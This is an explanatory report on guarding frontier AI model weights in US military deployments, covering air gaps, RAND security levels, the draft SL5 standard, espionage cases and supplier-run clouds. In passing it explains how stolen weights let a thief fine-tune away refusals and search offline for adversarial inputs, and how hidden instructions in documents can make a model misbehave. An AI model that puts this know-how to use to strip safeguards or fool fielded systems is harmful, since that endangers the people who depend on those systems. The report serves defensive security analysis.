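# Protecting frontier AI models from theft in military use: air gaps and separate defence models

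## What can be stolen and where military models run

The United States military runs commercial frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, on office networks, classified networks and a supercomputer that serves nuclear weapons research. A private company usually trains the model at great expense, then provides the military with a copy or a connection to one. A rival state that obtained the model could use it, copy it, or study it for weaknesses to exploit against the forces that depend on it. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how to prevent such theft and how much prevention is possible.

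When a model is copied by a thief, as with a blueprint, the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. But the thief doesn't have to manufacture anything, because the copied model works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable computers.

### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with a fixed set of other numbers over many steps, and calculates a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The fixed numbers are the model weights. In symbols, y = f(x; w), where x is the input text, w the weights and y the output.

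Training is the search for good values of w. A computer starts from random values, predicts the next word in a stretch of real text, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions on many expensive chips, the developer has a file of numbers that a computer can use to write code or summarise a report. One trillion weights at two bytes each come to two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive.

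Inference is the running of the finished model. When someone asks a question, the servers compute f(x; w) and return an answer, leaving the weights w unchanged. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, although a service for millions of people still needs whole data centres. Fine-tuning continues training from the finished weights on a far smaller set of examples and produces slightly different weights. A supplier might fine-tune a model to handle military abbreviations. Other people can use the same procedure to remove behaviour that the developer deliberately trained into the model.

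### Why a copy is worth more than access

Anyone with a subscription can use a frontier model, but a state might steal one partly to avoid the owner's oversight. A subscriber's questions pass through the owner's computers, where the owner can log them, filter them and close the account of anyone who seems to be planning an attack. A thief with the weights can run the model on private machines, where the owner can't see how it is used, cut off access or take the weights back.

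The thief can also remove the model's restrictions. A commercial model refuses certain requests because it was trained to, so the refusals are stored in w. Fine-tuning can overwrite them with very little computing compared with the original training run. Someone who only has access to the model's answers must find a way around the refusals each time, where the owner can observe the attempts.

For armed forces, the most serious consequence of stolen weights may be that an attacker can search for the model's failures offline. An attacker who has w can calculate how the output would shift for a small change in any part of the input (the gradient of f with respect to x). To fool a model that recognises vehicles in pictures, the attacker starts with a photograph of a tank, works out which tiny changes to the pixels would most reduce the model's confidence in "tank", makes them, and repeats until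 the model classifies the image as a lorry. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so with text the attacker can only use the gradient to choose candidate word swaps, then test them. With the weights, the attacker can run this search in private for months. People also find such inputs without the weights, but they need many more queries, which the owner may notice.

The fielded copy computes the same f with the same w, so an input that fools the stolen copy should also fool the fielded one, but only if it arrives intact. A pattern painted on a vehicle and seen at an angle through rain differs from the x that worked in the laboratory, and the software around a fielded model may alter or filter its inputs.

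How much a thief gains from stolen weights also depends on the thief's computing power. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says the American lead in computing makes unreleased weights high-value targets. A rival short of chips can steal weights instead of training its own model, but the same shortage would limit how many copies it could run and so reduce what it gained from the theft.

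Models also age quickly. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as telling reporters in September 2026 that "every month this industry changes — maybe every week". Michael was explaining why the Pentagon wants several suppliers, but at anything like that pace a stolen model would not stay at the frontier for long. The thief could still use it to find weaknesses for as long as the other side keeps the model in service.

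### Three kinds of loss

People who talk about "stealing a model" often conflate three different losses, and a measure that stops one may do nothing to stop the others.

Theft of the weights is the most complete loss. Models also memorise some of the text they train on, so if a supplier has fine-tuned one on classified documents, whoever holds the weights may be able to extract passages from those documents.

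An adversary can instead copy a model's abilities from its outputs, without obtaining the weights. In this method, called distillation, the adversary collects a large number of the model's answers and trains another model on them until it gives similar ones. The resulting model is an approximation, strong on the sort of task that the adversary sampled and weaker elsewhere. How close distillation gets to the original is one of the main points in dispute.

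An enemy can also learn how a fielded system behaves. It might discover that a drone's recognition software overlooks vehicles under a certain kind of netting, or that an intelligence tool gives too much weight to documents in a certain format. This knowledge can come from a captured device, a talkative operator, a leaked manual or patient observation of how the other side reacts. Limits on the size of outgoing files would not stop it from leaking, because it fits on a sheet of paper.

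An adversary may be able to gain some of that knowledge by subscribing to the commercial version of a model and learning how it fails. Securing the military copy does not prevent this. Whether the same failures occur in the military version depends on how much it differs from the public one. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official announcement that ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's version for the Pentagon, "brings a familiar commercial experience" to a secure setting and is "tailored to warfighter needs". These descriptions do not show how many weaknesses the two versions share.

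### Four places of exposure

The developer keeps the original weights on its servers, often with earlier versions from partway through training, and its researchers need to work with them. However well an army guards its copy, a thief can target the company's. CSIS cites warnings from FBI officials that China and other states are targeting American AI firms, and notes that OpenAI has reported breaches of its internal systems aimed at sensitive details of model design. Only a model held solely by the military avoids this problem, and someone still has to train it.

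A classified data centre holds a second copy of the model, behind guards and on a separate network, which makes it harder for outsiders to reach. The greater risk comes from those with a reason to be inside, such as administrators, maintenance staff and the firms that supply chips and software updates. Users also give the model secret material, so an intruder may find their questions more valuable than the weights.

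Troops, vehicles and drones can carry field devices, which are computers that run a model away from any data centre. Commanders want them because radio links can fail or be jammed. An enemy who captures one can work on it in a laboratory for as long as necessary. Field devices have limited power and memory, which mostly restricts them to small models, so losing one would rarely mean losing a frontier model. It could still expose how that side's equipment interprets sensor data and chooses actions.

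The fourth place is the channel that carries answers to users. Isolation can narrow it but can't close it, because a model that nobody can query is useless. An adversary who takes over a user's account or computer can read the answers, save them for distillation, or probe the model for failures. The number of answers an adversary can collect matters a good deal. One official, who wanted to work faster, complained to Vincent that the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform had no API, which would let programs send queries automatically. The lack of an API would also slow down anyone trying to collect millions of answers.

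### Air gaps, compartments and Impact Levels

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. Data crosses only when a person carries it on a disk or drive. People often use the term loosely for any network that is separate from the internet. The difference matters for model weights because a classified network can connect many bases and offices, and an intruder might reach the machine that holds the weights from many others on the network.

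A compartment is a set of secrets or systems open only to people who need it for their task, and a high clearance alone isn't enough for access. The Pentagon's special access programmes work this way. A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is a room or building that meets US construction standards for handling highly classified material, with rules on walls, locks, alarms and the phones that visitors must leave outside. A system can have a compartment, a SCIF or an air gap without having the others. A computer in a SCIF may well be on a network, and an air-gapped machine may be in a building with poor locks.

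For cloud computing the Pentagon uses a scale of Impact Levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the military's networking, sets out the levels in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025):

| Level | Information | Usual route of access |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and unclassified information of low sensitivity | The internet |
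| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, some of it in support of operations | Mainly NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Mainly NIPRNet |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret | SIPRNet, the military's secret network, or other approved circuits |

At Level 6, the supplier must dedicate the entire infrastructure to government use and keep it separate from its other systems. DISA still expects that infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the supplier's commercial offering, which makes it cheaper to build and easier to keep current. As a result, a flaw found in the commercial cloud may well exist in the secret one too, though an attacker would still need a way to reach it.

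The table has no Level 7 because DISA does not define one. Its January 2025 guide does not cover systems above secret. The Pentagon has still used the term, and journalists disagree about what it means. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes it as "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, wrote for DW that Levels 6 and 7 both stop at secret. Breaking Defense's reading fits DISA's definitions better, since Level 6 already runs up to secret and a seventh level with the same ceiling would add little. "Level 7" is best taken as shorthand for systems above secret, and outsiders cannot look up in DISA's guide what standard a supplier approved for it has met.

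### What the military runs now

The best-known transfer of frontier weights to a government machine took place at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* announced that OpenAI and Microsoft would put o1 or another o-series reasoning model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases. The account of the delivery comes from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

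Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August of that year that Venado was running o3 after a move to a classified network. The announcement describes the network as classified but never as air-gapped, and it does not mention the briefcases. *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), first published on 8 May, describes the machine as just then moving to the classified network, while Vox dates the move to August. The weights may therefore have reached Venado while it was still doing open research. The briefcases show that OpenAI was willing to let a copy of a current model leave its premises and took physical precautions on the way, but they don't show that o3 ran behind an air gap from its first day or that it does now.

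Venado belongs to the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. The Pentagon took a larger step on 1 May 2026, when it announced agreements with eight companies to put commercial AI on its own classified networks, at Levels 6 and 7. The companies are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, SpaceX (which by then included xAI, the maker of the Grok models) and Reflection, a start-up backed by NVIDIA. Anthropic, whose Claude model was already in use on classified networks, was not included after a dispute over limits on military use. Breaking Defense reported that some of the eight had contracts while others were still settling details, and that the Pentagon gave no date for making the models available.

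The eight companies differ in what they need to protect. Michael described them as a mix of open-source suppliers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure firms. If a supplier lets anyone download its weights, a classified network has no secret weights to guard, apart from whatever the military adds through fine-tuning. Closed models from OpenAI or Google have secret weights that must be guarded. Reflection is between the two for now. Martin calls it a maker of open-source AI, but Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to the defence secretary that it had not yet released a model publicly.

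Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter also shows how little outsiders know. Warren wrote that the Pentagon had disclosed hardly anything about the contracts, except that they allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She requested the full terms and asked ten questions, mostly about surveillance, autonomous weapons and the choice of suppliers. None of the questions was about who holds the weights on these networks or who would be held responsible if they were stolen.

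Far more people use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, according to *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), published by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, with clearance for Level 5. The platform serves a workforce of about 3 million. Official counts put its users at one million after two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and at 1.3 million by 1 May. In late September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said it had 1.7 million users, and that about half a million of them seemed to use the tools nearly every day. At the start of Trump's second term, Mazol said, the department had roughly 80,000 users of generative AI (Harper,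 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

That same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher number from another senior official. If the two figures count the same thing, they can't both be right, because one week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever logged on. The difference hardly matters for the question of theft. GenAI.mil users receive answers but not weights, so the platform adds a fourth channel, with well over a million accounts that an adversary might try to take over.

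Mazol said in September that the Pentagon would extend frontier models to SIPRNet, to JWICS (the network for top secret material) and to special access programmes. By then about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, Michael told reporters, and personnel were using ChatGPT and Grok on the Maven Smart System, the command and intelligence software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. In November the office in charge of these programmes became the Super Intelligence Office. Its programmes continue, but it has removed most of its officials' names from its website, and spokespersons would not confirm who directs Maven, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

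### Four positions

There are roughly four positions on how to protect these models. Some people would seal frontier models inside isolated facilities, with stricter separation than anything Los Alamos has described in public. Others would leave the models in clouds that the suppliers run and keep copies off field devices altogether. A third group wants separate, purpose-built defence models, no larger or more capable than each task requires, so that a theft does less damage. Sceptics think secrecy achieves little, because rivals can soon copy a model's abilities from its outputs or develop them on their own. Much of this disagreement is about facts that people can at least partly check: whether weights can leave through a narrow connection before anyone notices, whether an air gap holds against insiders, suppliers and attackers with capable AI of their own, whether an enemy can recover a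 model from captured equipment, and how long a stolen model keeps its lead. The rest is about authority, since a company that owns the weights and a government that depends on them may disagree about how much protection is enough and who gets to inspect it.

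## The case for sealing frontier models in isolated facilities

Advocates of sealing frontier models in isolated facilities often compare the models to nuclear secrets. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that the laboratories building the most advanced models are closer to private nuclear facilities than to pharmaceutical firms, and that the government should treat high-risk models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Arnold, a political scientist who has written a good deal about the harm that excessive government secrecy does, would leave low-risk models almost free of regulation. Only the riskiest models would have to run in government-audited data centres with staff who hold federal clearances.

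Supporters of sealing frontier models in isolated facilities argue that capable states are trying to steal American models and that ordinary company security can't stop them.

### The espionage record

Several former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that foreign spies are targeting American AI companies. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said that government secrets will always attract foreign spies, but that China's Ministry of State Security is now "looking at frontier model companies" too. H. R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said American counterintelligence had fallen far behind, in part because the fight against terrorism after 2001 drew resources away from tracking Chinese attempts to place spies in American firms. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*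 (2026) adds that the White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI, but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it has for quantum research.

The witnesses gave their judgement, and Defense One's report gives examples of other kinds of theft: military aircraft data taken years ago, and recent accusations that Chinese firms covertly used American models to improve their own. A month earlier, members of the House Select Committee on China described a similar mixture of economic espionage, cyber operations and commercial investment, according to IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets* (2026).

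The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Ding began taking confidential files about three years later, while being courted by an early-stage Chinese technology company. Prosecutors said the files described the hardware and software platform that let Google's supercomputing data centres train large models, and included chip blueprints. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took thousands of pages and acted for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

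On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood. Chhabria wrote in the ruling that the evidence showed thefts that were "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese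 entities over trade secret theft* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

The Ding case is weak evidence that China's government steals models, because the court did not find that Ding worked for a state and the files were about chips and data centres, not model weights. It is better evidence that AI companies are vulnerable to theft. Google has a strong reputation for security, yet a thief whom the judge thought feeble still took thousands of pages. A patient, well-funded intelligence service could presumably do better.

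Weights have also leaked by other routes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the non-profit research organisation RAND, says that at least one of the most capable models of its time has leaked irreversibly, and arguably two. Its examples are a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Nobody has publicly tied either leak to an intelligence service. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of how its AI systems were designed. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used access that Anthropic had given to a contractor to reach Mythos Preview, a model released to only a few users, on the day of its launch. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents and treats the Anthropic one as more worrying. As described, though, the group reached the model but did not take its weights.

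No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. Proponents of isolation can reasonably answer that the victim may not notice such a theft, and that neither side has much reason to announce one. Arnold reports a stronger claim from Gladstone AI, a firm that studied the laboratories in 2025 with unusual inside access. According to Gladstone, Chinese intelligence can probably already reach important secrets, including weights. Gladstone also described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for under $20,000, and one that uses the power drawn by the hardware to work out the structure of a small model. These findings make undetected theft plausible without showing that it has happened.

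A state might want a frontier model's weights even if it lacks the chips to run a huge model for many users. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* explains that Chinese developers could distil a stolen, unreleased American model into smaller ones that need far less computing power. The article also notes that the Chinese military already uses American open-weight models, so it would probably find a use for stolen ones.

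### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND's 2024 report gave companies and governments a common scale for stating which attackers a company's security could withstand. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and 6 government information security specialists, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at a model's weights. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully on a real digital system. They also included vectors that most of the commenting experts thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts had seen states use but that had left no public evidence.

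RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by skill, money and prior access, and asked the experts how feasible each vector would be for each class. The published scores are rounded averages of their answers. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, so a score may reflect the opinions of a few people.

Each security level corresponds to a class of attacker:

| Level | Attackers the defences should withstand |
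|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more skilled groups |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

RAND treats the classes as points on a continuum, so a developer may be partway between levels. The scale measures only the protection of weights. RAND chose weights because they combine everything expensive about a model, namely data, research and computing. It cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with the finished weights. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, to run the weights, but might be able to deduce it from them.

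RAND also thought weights were easier to guard than most secrets. Few people at a company need to read all the weights directly, and their size makes copying them easier to notice than copying a design idea such as the architecture, which an engineer can memorise.

### The level developers have reached

No developer has published an independent audit against the scale, so the estimates come from people who deal with the companies or read their documents. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants American developers to be able to adopt the top level. In a May 2025 talk, she guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have some SL4 measures, and that some were much further behind (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*). She stressed that this was a personal estimate.

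*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reviewed the companies' own statements and found Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 entirely credible. It put OpenAI slightly above SL2 and did not accept xAI's claim that its security would stop a motivated thief without state backing. In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3.

If these estimates are about right, the companies improved by up to one level in a year and are still two levels below SL5, the top level. A company at SL3 should be able to stop a criminal gang, but not a determined intelligence service. The estimates are rough, but they are all well below SL5, and they are probably the best support for the claim that ordinary company security can't stop a state.

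### The draft SL5 standard

RAND defines its top security level by the attacker it must withstand, but a builder needs specifications, such as how thick to make the walls and who may hold the keys. In March 2026, Thiergart's task force published a first attempt at these, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It lists requirements that companies would have to start working on years ahead, such as those for buildings and chip features, and leaves most of the others to later versions. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, although being thanked does not imply agreement.

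The case for isolation assumes an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years on it with a budget of up to $1 billion. The attackers also have state infrastructure and access built up over decades. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how such a group could attack in several ways at once. Its hackers could attack the network while case officers recruit employees, logistics staff tamper with hardware on the way to the site, and specialists measure the building's power use and radio emissions. A budget of $1 billion is more than twelve times the reported cost of training GPT-4. A state would be unlikely to spend that much to save on training, but it would do so for a model that it couldn't build itself, or couldn't build soon enough.

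Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a model that can automate AI research. They want to protect it from sabotage as well as theft, and also to protect the research software and the model's inputs and outputs. The same design can protect a military model that summarises intelligence reports, because a thief would use the same methods, although such a model is a less obvious candidate.

Everything runs on a network with no outside connection. The network may have several sites, including offices in cities, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices in sequence, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. The network is air-gapped in the sense that no cable leads to the internet, but cables do leave the building. The draft lists as an open question whether long-distance links can withstand attack by a state at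 all.

The weight enclaves are inside this network and are the only places where systems may access the weights directly. Training, fine-tuning, inference and research on a model's internal workings all happen there. Each enclave occupies a single physical facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Hardware limits how fast data can leave it, so a terabyte-sized file would take too long to copy out. Anyone with a legitimate need to move more must carry it on encrypted drives under guard, much as OpenAI carried o3's weights to Los Alamos in locked briefcases.

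An enclave may run only programs that the organisation has approved and signed. For example, a researcher who wants to try a new way of fine-tuning the model writes the program outside the enclave, in the wider sealed network. The organisation tests the program, then adds a cryptographic signature, a code that anyone can check but only the key's holder can produce. The enclave's chips check the signature before running the program and block it if anything has changed since it was signed. Nobody may experiment by typing commands directly into the enclave, which is how a lot of AI research is done at present. The rules are looser in the wider network, where AI models may write and run their own experiments inside confined environments.

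A signature shows who approved a program but doesn't prove that the program is harmless. An attacker might also run several approved operations in a sequence that leaks data, even though each is harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chips enforce an approved order of operations, but say current products have no mechanism for this.

Every computer on the network, and every place where people access it, must be inside a "red zone" built to an applicable subset of the government's rules for SCIFs. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell that muffles sound. The zone has no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. People enter through a mantrap, a small chamber whose two doors interlock so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. Shielding and filtered power stop outsiders from reading the equipment's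 stray signals. Computers that process the weights also sit in shielded racks, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

The organisation assigns each job to one of five sensitivity levels, ranging from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. All employees fill in a private version of the government's background questionnaire, and at the top two levels investigators also interview them and their referees. Checks recur every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, employees must report foreign contacts. From the fourth, they must also give notice of travel, and at the fifth they must also accept restrictions after they leave the job. Only people at the fifth level may enter a red zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights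 need approval from two people, including at least one custodian, so a spy would have to recruit or deceive two people instead of one.

Buyers must inspect critical hardware before first use, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests, and require their suppliers' suppliers to follow the same rules. They also need to negotiate with chip makers before a chip's design is final, because nobody can add the necessary security features later. All outside data must be held in a separate area for screening, since a document may contain hidden instructions that make a model misbehave or text meant to corrupt its training. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening does not work well enough against sophisticated attackers.

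The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify the building, whereas a government SCIF needs official accreditation. Its appendix includes the question of whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. The problem mostly disappears if the site belongs to the military, because the government can accredit it in the usual way.

### What a classified military site already has

Military sites start ahead of private companies in several respects, including accreditation. The complete standard will build on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's tier for secret data, so an approved Level 6 system already meets many of the basic requirements. Sites that handle the most sensitive intelligence have sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Their staff hold clearances based on government records that private investigators can't search, and an executive order requires organisations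 with classified information to run insider-threat programmes. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five levels of vetting as the closest private substitute for these measures, but doubt that it is adequate. Governments and their contractors can also buy encryption devices certified to a higher standard than the draft standard requires, and can use the Trusted Foundry programme, a vetted source of chips that is closed to companies without government work.

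A military site already has most of what it needs to control entry and vet staff, but it is less likely to have the AI-specific parts of the design. Ordinary SCIF rules don't require a separate enclave around model weights, with a cap on outgoing data and a ban on interactive programming. They require protective conduits only for unencrypted lines, while the draft also requires them for encrypted traffic from an enclave. Many sites would also have to add shielded racks for the machines that hold the weights and start screening every incoming document for attacks on the model. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet published a line-by-line comparison with Level 6, so the full list of additions is not known.

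One difference is a matter of principle and would be hard to fix with equipment. The draft calls for as little software as possible near the weights, because every extra program gives an attacker something to exploit. But DISA prefers secret clouds that closely copy the commercial ones, which means running more software.

The number of users is another obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for a laboratory that uses its best models internally, and they place every access point in a red zone. The Pentagon wants frontier models on networks that reach offices and bases around the world. To follow the draft literally, it would have to build a SCIF-grade room around every terminal that can query the model, or put the model on a much smaller network. An army seems most likely to compromise by leaving the terminals where they are and sealing only the enclave. The weights would still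 have the strictest protection, but an adversary could collect the model's answers more easily.

### Keeping secrets from the model's owner

Some support for air-gapped military AI comes from concern about the risks of using a model through a supplier's cloud, rather than about theft of the model. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) recommends language models on isolated networks for national defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. Two researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the American military, wrote the February 2026 report with sponsorship from the Department of the Air Force's AI Accelerator. They warn in the abstract that with a cloud model, sensitive material may leak through training data, hidden instructions in a document may trick the model into revealing secrets, and undisclosed biases may affect its reports.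 Their example is Samsung, whose proprietary source code leaked through ChatGPT.

Viggh and Tsagaratos want to protect what users tell the model, including from the supplier, since a cloud provider can see every query. They do not list theft of weights among their concerns. An air gap serves their purpose well, but it would do so equally well for an open-weight model, whose weights nobody would need to steal because anybody could download them.

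Hiding an army's questions from the supplier can conflict with protecting the model's weights from theft. An army that wants to keep its questions private will ask for its own copy of the model in its own building, and each copy gives thieves another target. A developer that wants to protect its weights will prefer fewer copies and will want to monitor how people use them, because unusual queries may be the first sign of an attack. The Lincoln Laboratory report therefore supports isolated networks for military AI but adds little to the argument that the weights need the protection of a state secret.

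### The costs, and what proponents reply

Isolation slows research. Thiergart, who wants SL5, said in the 2025 talk that dividing information as strictly as government programmes do would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI companies. Programmers who must wait for tests and a signature before each run will try fewer ideas.

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, told AI Frontiers that critics exaggerate this burden. Nevo said the extreme rules would affect only small groups, because most work at a laboratory does not require reading the full model's weights. The draft standard partly supports this view, since its rules are looser for code outside the enclaves. But it puts the whole sealed network in red zones, where anyone without the top clearance needs a constant escort, so the rules would still affect researchers who never touch the weights.

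Nevo's reply also works only if the weights are the secret to protect. Arnold wants to classify the methods for building models too, and a later RAND report gives a reason to do so. Better algorithms have roughly tripled effective computing power each year, so a rival who learned them could save years of work. But methods exist in code, documents and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. Companies can't lock them in one room, though RAND thinks they can protect them better than they do now. To keep methods secret, a company would have to restrict what its researchers tell one another, which would cause the loss of productivity that Nevo says it can avoid.

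Training across several sites would become very difficult. Chips that train a model together normally combine their corrections to the weights after every step, often within seconds, and a full set of corrections can be as large as the model itself. Enclaves in different cities could not send that much data over a capped connection, so couriers would have to carry it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest exchanging updates once a day for one type of training, but they call the idea speculative. They say training across distant sites may be infeasible and ask for other ideas. A developer can avoid the problem by training in one very large data centre, if it can find enough electricity there. A military site that runs a finished model in one building hardly has this problem.

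The shortage of people may be harder to solve. A government background check can take months or years. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and many of them might never pass one. Others would refuse the conditions. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, said that engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would go to work at a start-up instead. Magnier (2026) reports in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* that some witnesses at the June hearing warned against broad measures aimed at China. A vetting system that excluded people because of their Chinese origin would deprive American laboratories of some of the people their lead depends on.

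Thiergart responds by proposing a faster vetting system, open to anyone who can pass it and wants to work for the American side, citizen or not. Stronger technical controls would have to make up for what the checks miss. Under the draft, engineers could also stay in San Francisco, working in a red-zone office with an encrypted link to the data centre. This addresses the objection about North Dakota, but it relies on long-distance links whose security the draft does not resolve.

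Isolation could also make the model less useful. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an unsolved problem whether a developer could keep offering inference at SL5 at all. This matters more to an army than to a laboratory that could use its best model privately for research, because the army acquired the model to answer many people's questions.

The task force aims for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but OpenAI says it expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, so protection designed for that moment could easily arrive after it. The models that the military runs on classified networks today will be obsolete by then. Proponents see the delay as a reason to begin now, since buildings and chips take years and can't be rushed in a crisis. The task force wants companies to prepare the slow parts so that they could switch to the full SL5 regime within six months of deciding to,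 but it doesn't ask them to work under SL5 rules in the meantime. Thiergart adds that partial measures also help, because each one makes an attack more expensive.

These burdens fall mostly on the companies that develop models. A weapons laboratory already has guards and cleared staff and is used to slow procedures, so it could add an enclave around its copy of a model at comparatively little expense. But the proponents' plan works only if developers accept isolation too, because an intelligence service could still steal the original from a company that stays near SL3.

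## The case for supplier-run clouds and no copies on field devices

Each extra copy of a model gives thieves another target, so one way to limit theft is for the developer to run the military service on servers its own staff maintain. Troops send questions over a military network and receive answers. No vehicle, drone or laptop carries the weights, so an enemy who captures one can't steal the model from it, though they may find some saved answers.

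The developer also keeps the same oversight it has over ordinary subscribers, and can replace a model if someone finds a serious flaw in it. Once it has handed over a copy, it can't do either on its own.

### OpenAI's terms

The clearest published example is OpenAI's, although the company had a purpose other than preventing theft. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings, and it published its account and some of the contract the next day. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the deployment is "cloud-only". OpenAI runs the "safety stack", the layers of safeguards around the model, and keeps full discretion over it. The stack includes classifiers, programs that flag suspect requests or answers, which OpenAI can update. Engineers with security clearances help the government's users, and cleared safety researchers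 are "in the loop", though OpenAI doesn't explain how much they see.

OpenAI also refuses to put its models on field devices, saying that someone could use such devices for autonomous lethal weapons. Its announcement does not mention theft. The rule does keep frontier weights out of equipment that an enemy could capture, but only as a side effect. If OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on safeguards for autonomous weapons, OpenAI's stated reason for the rule would no longer apply, and they could allow field copies without considering what an enemy could do with a captured one.

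Much the same is true of the classifiers OpenAI runs to detect breaches of its limits on uses such as domestic surveillance. An intruder collecting answers to train a rival model would ask many ordinary questions, and a classifier built to spot surveillance would probably not flag them. But because OpenAI already runs classifiers, it could add a check for bulk collection fairly easily.

This arrangement also creates risks. OpenAI's engineers are extra insiders whom a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit. If OpenAI can send new classifiers into a classified system, an attacker who secretly took over the company's software process might send something in by the same route.

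"Cloud-only" also leaves open where the servers are and who owns them. A year earlier OpenAI had carried o3's weights to Los Alamos, so it has no general objection to copies outside its own premises. Outsiders can't tell whether the February terms carried over into the Pentagon's agreements of May 2026.

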